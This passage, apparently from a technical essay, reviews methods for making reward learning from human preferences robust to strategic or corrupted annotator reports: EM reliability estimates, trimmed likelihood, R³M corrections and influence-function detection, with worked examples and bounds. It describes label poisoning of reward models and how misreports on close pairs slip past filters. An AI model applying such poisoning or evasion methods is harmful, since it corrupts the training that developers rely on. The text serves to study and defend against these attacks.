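Agreement can't show that the majority is right, either. Hao and Duan construct a case in which one annotator is always right and all the others are always wrong, and EM returns the majority's answers. The reports alone can't rule this out, because if both responses start out equally likely to be better, reversing which response is better in every pair and replacing every reliability w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the reports unchanged. EM chooses the majority's answers only because it starts from the assumption that annotators are usually right. Some questions with known answers would show which explanation is correct, but there may be none when annotators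 are judging tone or style.

### Trimming the reports that fit worst

Another approach assumes a limit on how much of the data is bad. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including both the reports and the features of the responses. It also assumes that the remaining reports follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

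Mandal and colleagues estimate the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the share ε of the reports that fit worst. Their algorithm keeps the reports that best fit the current reward weights, refits the weights to those reports, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. The developer has to choose ε in advance.

The contract example shows what trimming does to reports on a single pair. The policy columns use β = 0.5, as before.

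| Reports for A, out of 100 | Share trimmed | Reward gap, all reports | Reward gap, trimmed | Policy gives A, all reports | Policy gives A, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 (all truthful) | 10% | 0.99 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 63 (10 misreports) | 10% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 43 (30 misreports) | 30% | −0.28 | −1.48 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With ten misreports, trimming removes ten reports for B and brings the gap closer to its true value of 0.99. When everyone is truthful, it removes ten honest reports for B and overstates the gap. With 30 misreports, B has the majority, so trimming removes 30 honest reports for A and makes the damage much worse.

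Trimming also barely reduces the incentive to lie. When ten annotators switch from A to B, the policy's probability of giving A falls by 21 percentage points without trimming and by 19 with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on corrupted data partly because a robust estimator can limit the harm from a given number of false reports without making honesty any more attractive.

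### How the error grows with the corrupted share

Mandal and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. If the pairs in the dataset differ in every feature, the bound grows almost in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. If the data cover only what matters for the best policy, it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on the exact assumption. Cutting the corrupted share from 10 to 1 per cent divides the bound by about 5 in the first case, and by about 3.2 or 1.8 in the second.

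The limits are loose at realistic sizes. With 16 features and one response per prompt, the √ε version gives a limit of 6.4 for ε = 0.01, before several constants are included, although the rewards can only range from −4 to 4. The version that is almost proportional to ε requires data coverage of at least 5ε. If feature vectors have length at most 1, no dataset with 16 features can meet this condition when ε is above 5 per cent. The theorem therefore does not cover a strategic annotator who supplies a fifth of the reports.

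Some of this error is unavoidable. If 63 of 100 reports favour A and up to ten may be false, then anywhere from 53 to 73 would favour A if every annotator answered truthfully, and the reward gap could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.99. Collecting more reports in the same proportions would not narrow the range of possible reward gaps.

Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in preliminary simulations of a grid world, and they leave language models to future work.

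### A correction for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the reports but let the model explain some of them away. Their method, R³M, adds a correction δ to each comparison, so the loss becomes

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + δ ) + λ|δ|

The second term makes corrections costly, so most of them stay at zero. For a given reward model, the best correction is

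δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)], 0 )

Suppose λ = 0.2 and an annotator chooses a response that the reward model scores 3 points below the other. The correction is then 1.39 + 3 = 4.39. Under the ordinary loss, this label would pull the two scores together with a strength of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The correction reduces that strength to 0.2, so λ caps the influence of any one label. The method needs very little extra computation and also works with DPO.

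Like trimming, the ceiling reduces the influence of honest annotators who disagree with the majority. With λ = 0.5, the 73 to 27 split among truthful annotators gives an estimated gap of 1.48 instead of 0.99.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, m is the number of prompt-response combinations and n is the total number of comparisons. They assume that the size of each distortion is bounded. As the dataset grows, the error approaches zero if the number of false answers stays at 100, but it may not if 1% of answers are always false.

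This theorem sets the penalty to 1/n on the average loss, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that setting every correction is zero, and R³M is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound therefore applies equally to standard training and doesn't show that the corrections help.

The case for R³M therefore rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels they had corrupted in three ways, including making errors more likely on close calls and imitating people who give too much weight to what happened last. R³M did better than the standard method on all the robot tasks. For dialogue and summarisation, they trained Llama-2 7B and used Claude 3 as the judge. The DPO version of R³M beat ordinary DPO on the original data and after they randomly flipped some of the labels.

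Bukharin and colleagues infer from the gain on the original data that those data very probably contain a small share of corrupted labels. They may be right, but limiting each report's influence could also produce the gain by keeping DPO from memorising ordinary disagreement.

### Tracing harmful reports with influence functions

A developer with a small set of trusted comparisons can ask which training reports make the reward model worse on that set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate this without retraining the model for each report. The influence of report i on the trusted set is

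−(∇L_trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which the report's loss changes fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Together they predict how the model's parameters would move if the report had slightly more weight. The remaining factor, ∇L_trusted, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the trusted comparisons. A positive score means the report is harmful, because giving it more weight would increase that loss.

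For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Their method took about 11 hours to process 100,000 comparisons, compared with 29 for an earlier method.

The detection tests used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with some labels flipped so that the longer or the more flattering response won. This changed 6.56 per cent of labels in the length test and 4.17 per cent in the flattery test. In the trusted sets, the winning responses were concise for the length test and objective and unflattering for the flattery test. Influence scores had an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one, of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Other scoring methods scored about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence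 scores also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5 percentage points for length and 15 for flattery.

These results suggest the detector is accurate enough for choosing reports to review, but not for deleting them automatically. An AUC of 0.80 could mean, for example, that it catches 70 per cent of the flipped labels and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the others. At those rates, only about one in six of the labels flagged in the length test would be flipped.

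Min and colleagues also applied the length detector to the original labels and had people check the 100 labels it scored as most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 wrong. The detector had found a concentration of doubtful labels, but deleting all 100 would have removed 38 good ones.

A second experiment used the influence scores to correct an annotator instead of the data. A simulated expert, Alice, labeled 432 pairs, and a simulated non-expert, Bob, labeled 8,218. Both chose responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob started with the wrong weights. The researchers used the scores to separate his helpful labels from his harmful ones and adjusted his weights accordingly. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 per cent.

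This could help an honest annotator learn the developer's standard, but it could equally show a strategic annotator which reports to change in order to look like an expert.

### The trusted set decides what counts as harm

In the contract example, suppose that ten annotators falsely report B, so that only 63 of 100 training reports favour A, while the trusted set has the correct split of 73 to 27. Every report for B then gets the same harmful score, 0.27, and every report for A gets the same helpful score. A developer can't use the score to separate the ten false reports for B from the 27 honest ones, and deleting every report scored as harmful would leave only reports for A.

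The choice of trusted comparisons matters even more when they reflect a particular taste. If the winners in the trusted set are concise, honest labels that favor long responses look harmful. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 trusted comparisons could be enough. Such a small set keeps costs down, but it also lets a handful of people define what counts as bias. When they took the trusted set from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. A developer using iterative learning would probably have to keep renewing the trusted set with labels from people whose honesty is not in doubt, because the policy's responses change from round to round.

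### Filters over several rounds

Most of this evidence comes from single datasets. Hao and Duan's 20-round GPT-2 experiment is an exception, and EM did badly in it. EM's regret per round also didn't fall over time in their simulations with 50 annotators.

Carrying reliability estimates from one round to the next can entrench an early mistake. Suppose the developer starts round 2 with the reliabilities estimated for the five annotators after two passes. On a new prompt, annotator 1 prefers the short response and the other four prefer the long one. The first E-step still gives the short response a 96 per cent chance of being better, because annotator 1's vote has so much weight and annotator 5's counts in reverse. Treating any reliability below 0.5 as 0.5 would stop the reversal, but the short response would still be slightly ahead.

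Theory about repeated rounds is more developed for learners that observe rewards directly than for those that learn from preferences. Mandal and colleagues cite reward-based methods that tolerate a corrupted share of up to about 1/√T over T rounds, which is 14 per cent for 52 rounds and 1 per cent for 10,000. They also cite one that tolerates a constant corrupted share, even when the attacker adapts. Work on learning from preferences continues, for example in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

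### Filters compared with incentives

Filters have practical advantages over payments and strategyproof rules. A developer can apply them to old data, and they reduce the effect of careless answers as well as strategic ones. The median method requires a policy whose features the developer can set independently, and a payment scheme can fail if annotators care about something other than money, but filters have neither limitation.

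Annotators can adapt to filtering, which weakens it. When the true reward gap between two responses is 3, 95 per cent of honest annotators would choose the better one, so a false report stands out. When the gap is 0.2, 45 per cent would choose the worse one, so a false report looks ordinary. Someone who misreports only on close pairs will therefore get past most filters, just as they would pass test questions. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts labels to damage a model, is even harder to filter because the attacker may study the defence first.

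Dishonest annotators cause more trouble when they coordinate, because thirty who all report B can become the majority that the filter treats as correct. Paying annotators for agreement has the same problem, but checking their labels against later outcomes does not.

Like payments for agreement, filters give annotators with unusual preferences a reason to hide them if people lose work over low reliability scores. The developer would then see agreement rise and could easily conclude that the data had improved.

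The developer could instead keep several reward models, one for each group of similar annotators, so that a minority's reports don't count as errors. This protects honest dissent, but it also protects a strategic annotator who pretends to belong to a minority, as annotator 1 did against MaxMin-RLHF. A more cautious way to use filters is to have a person review suspicious reports and to record whose reports the filter flags most often. If the flagged reports come mainly from one region, profession or school of thought, the developer should find out whether those annotators disagree with the majority before removing anything.
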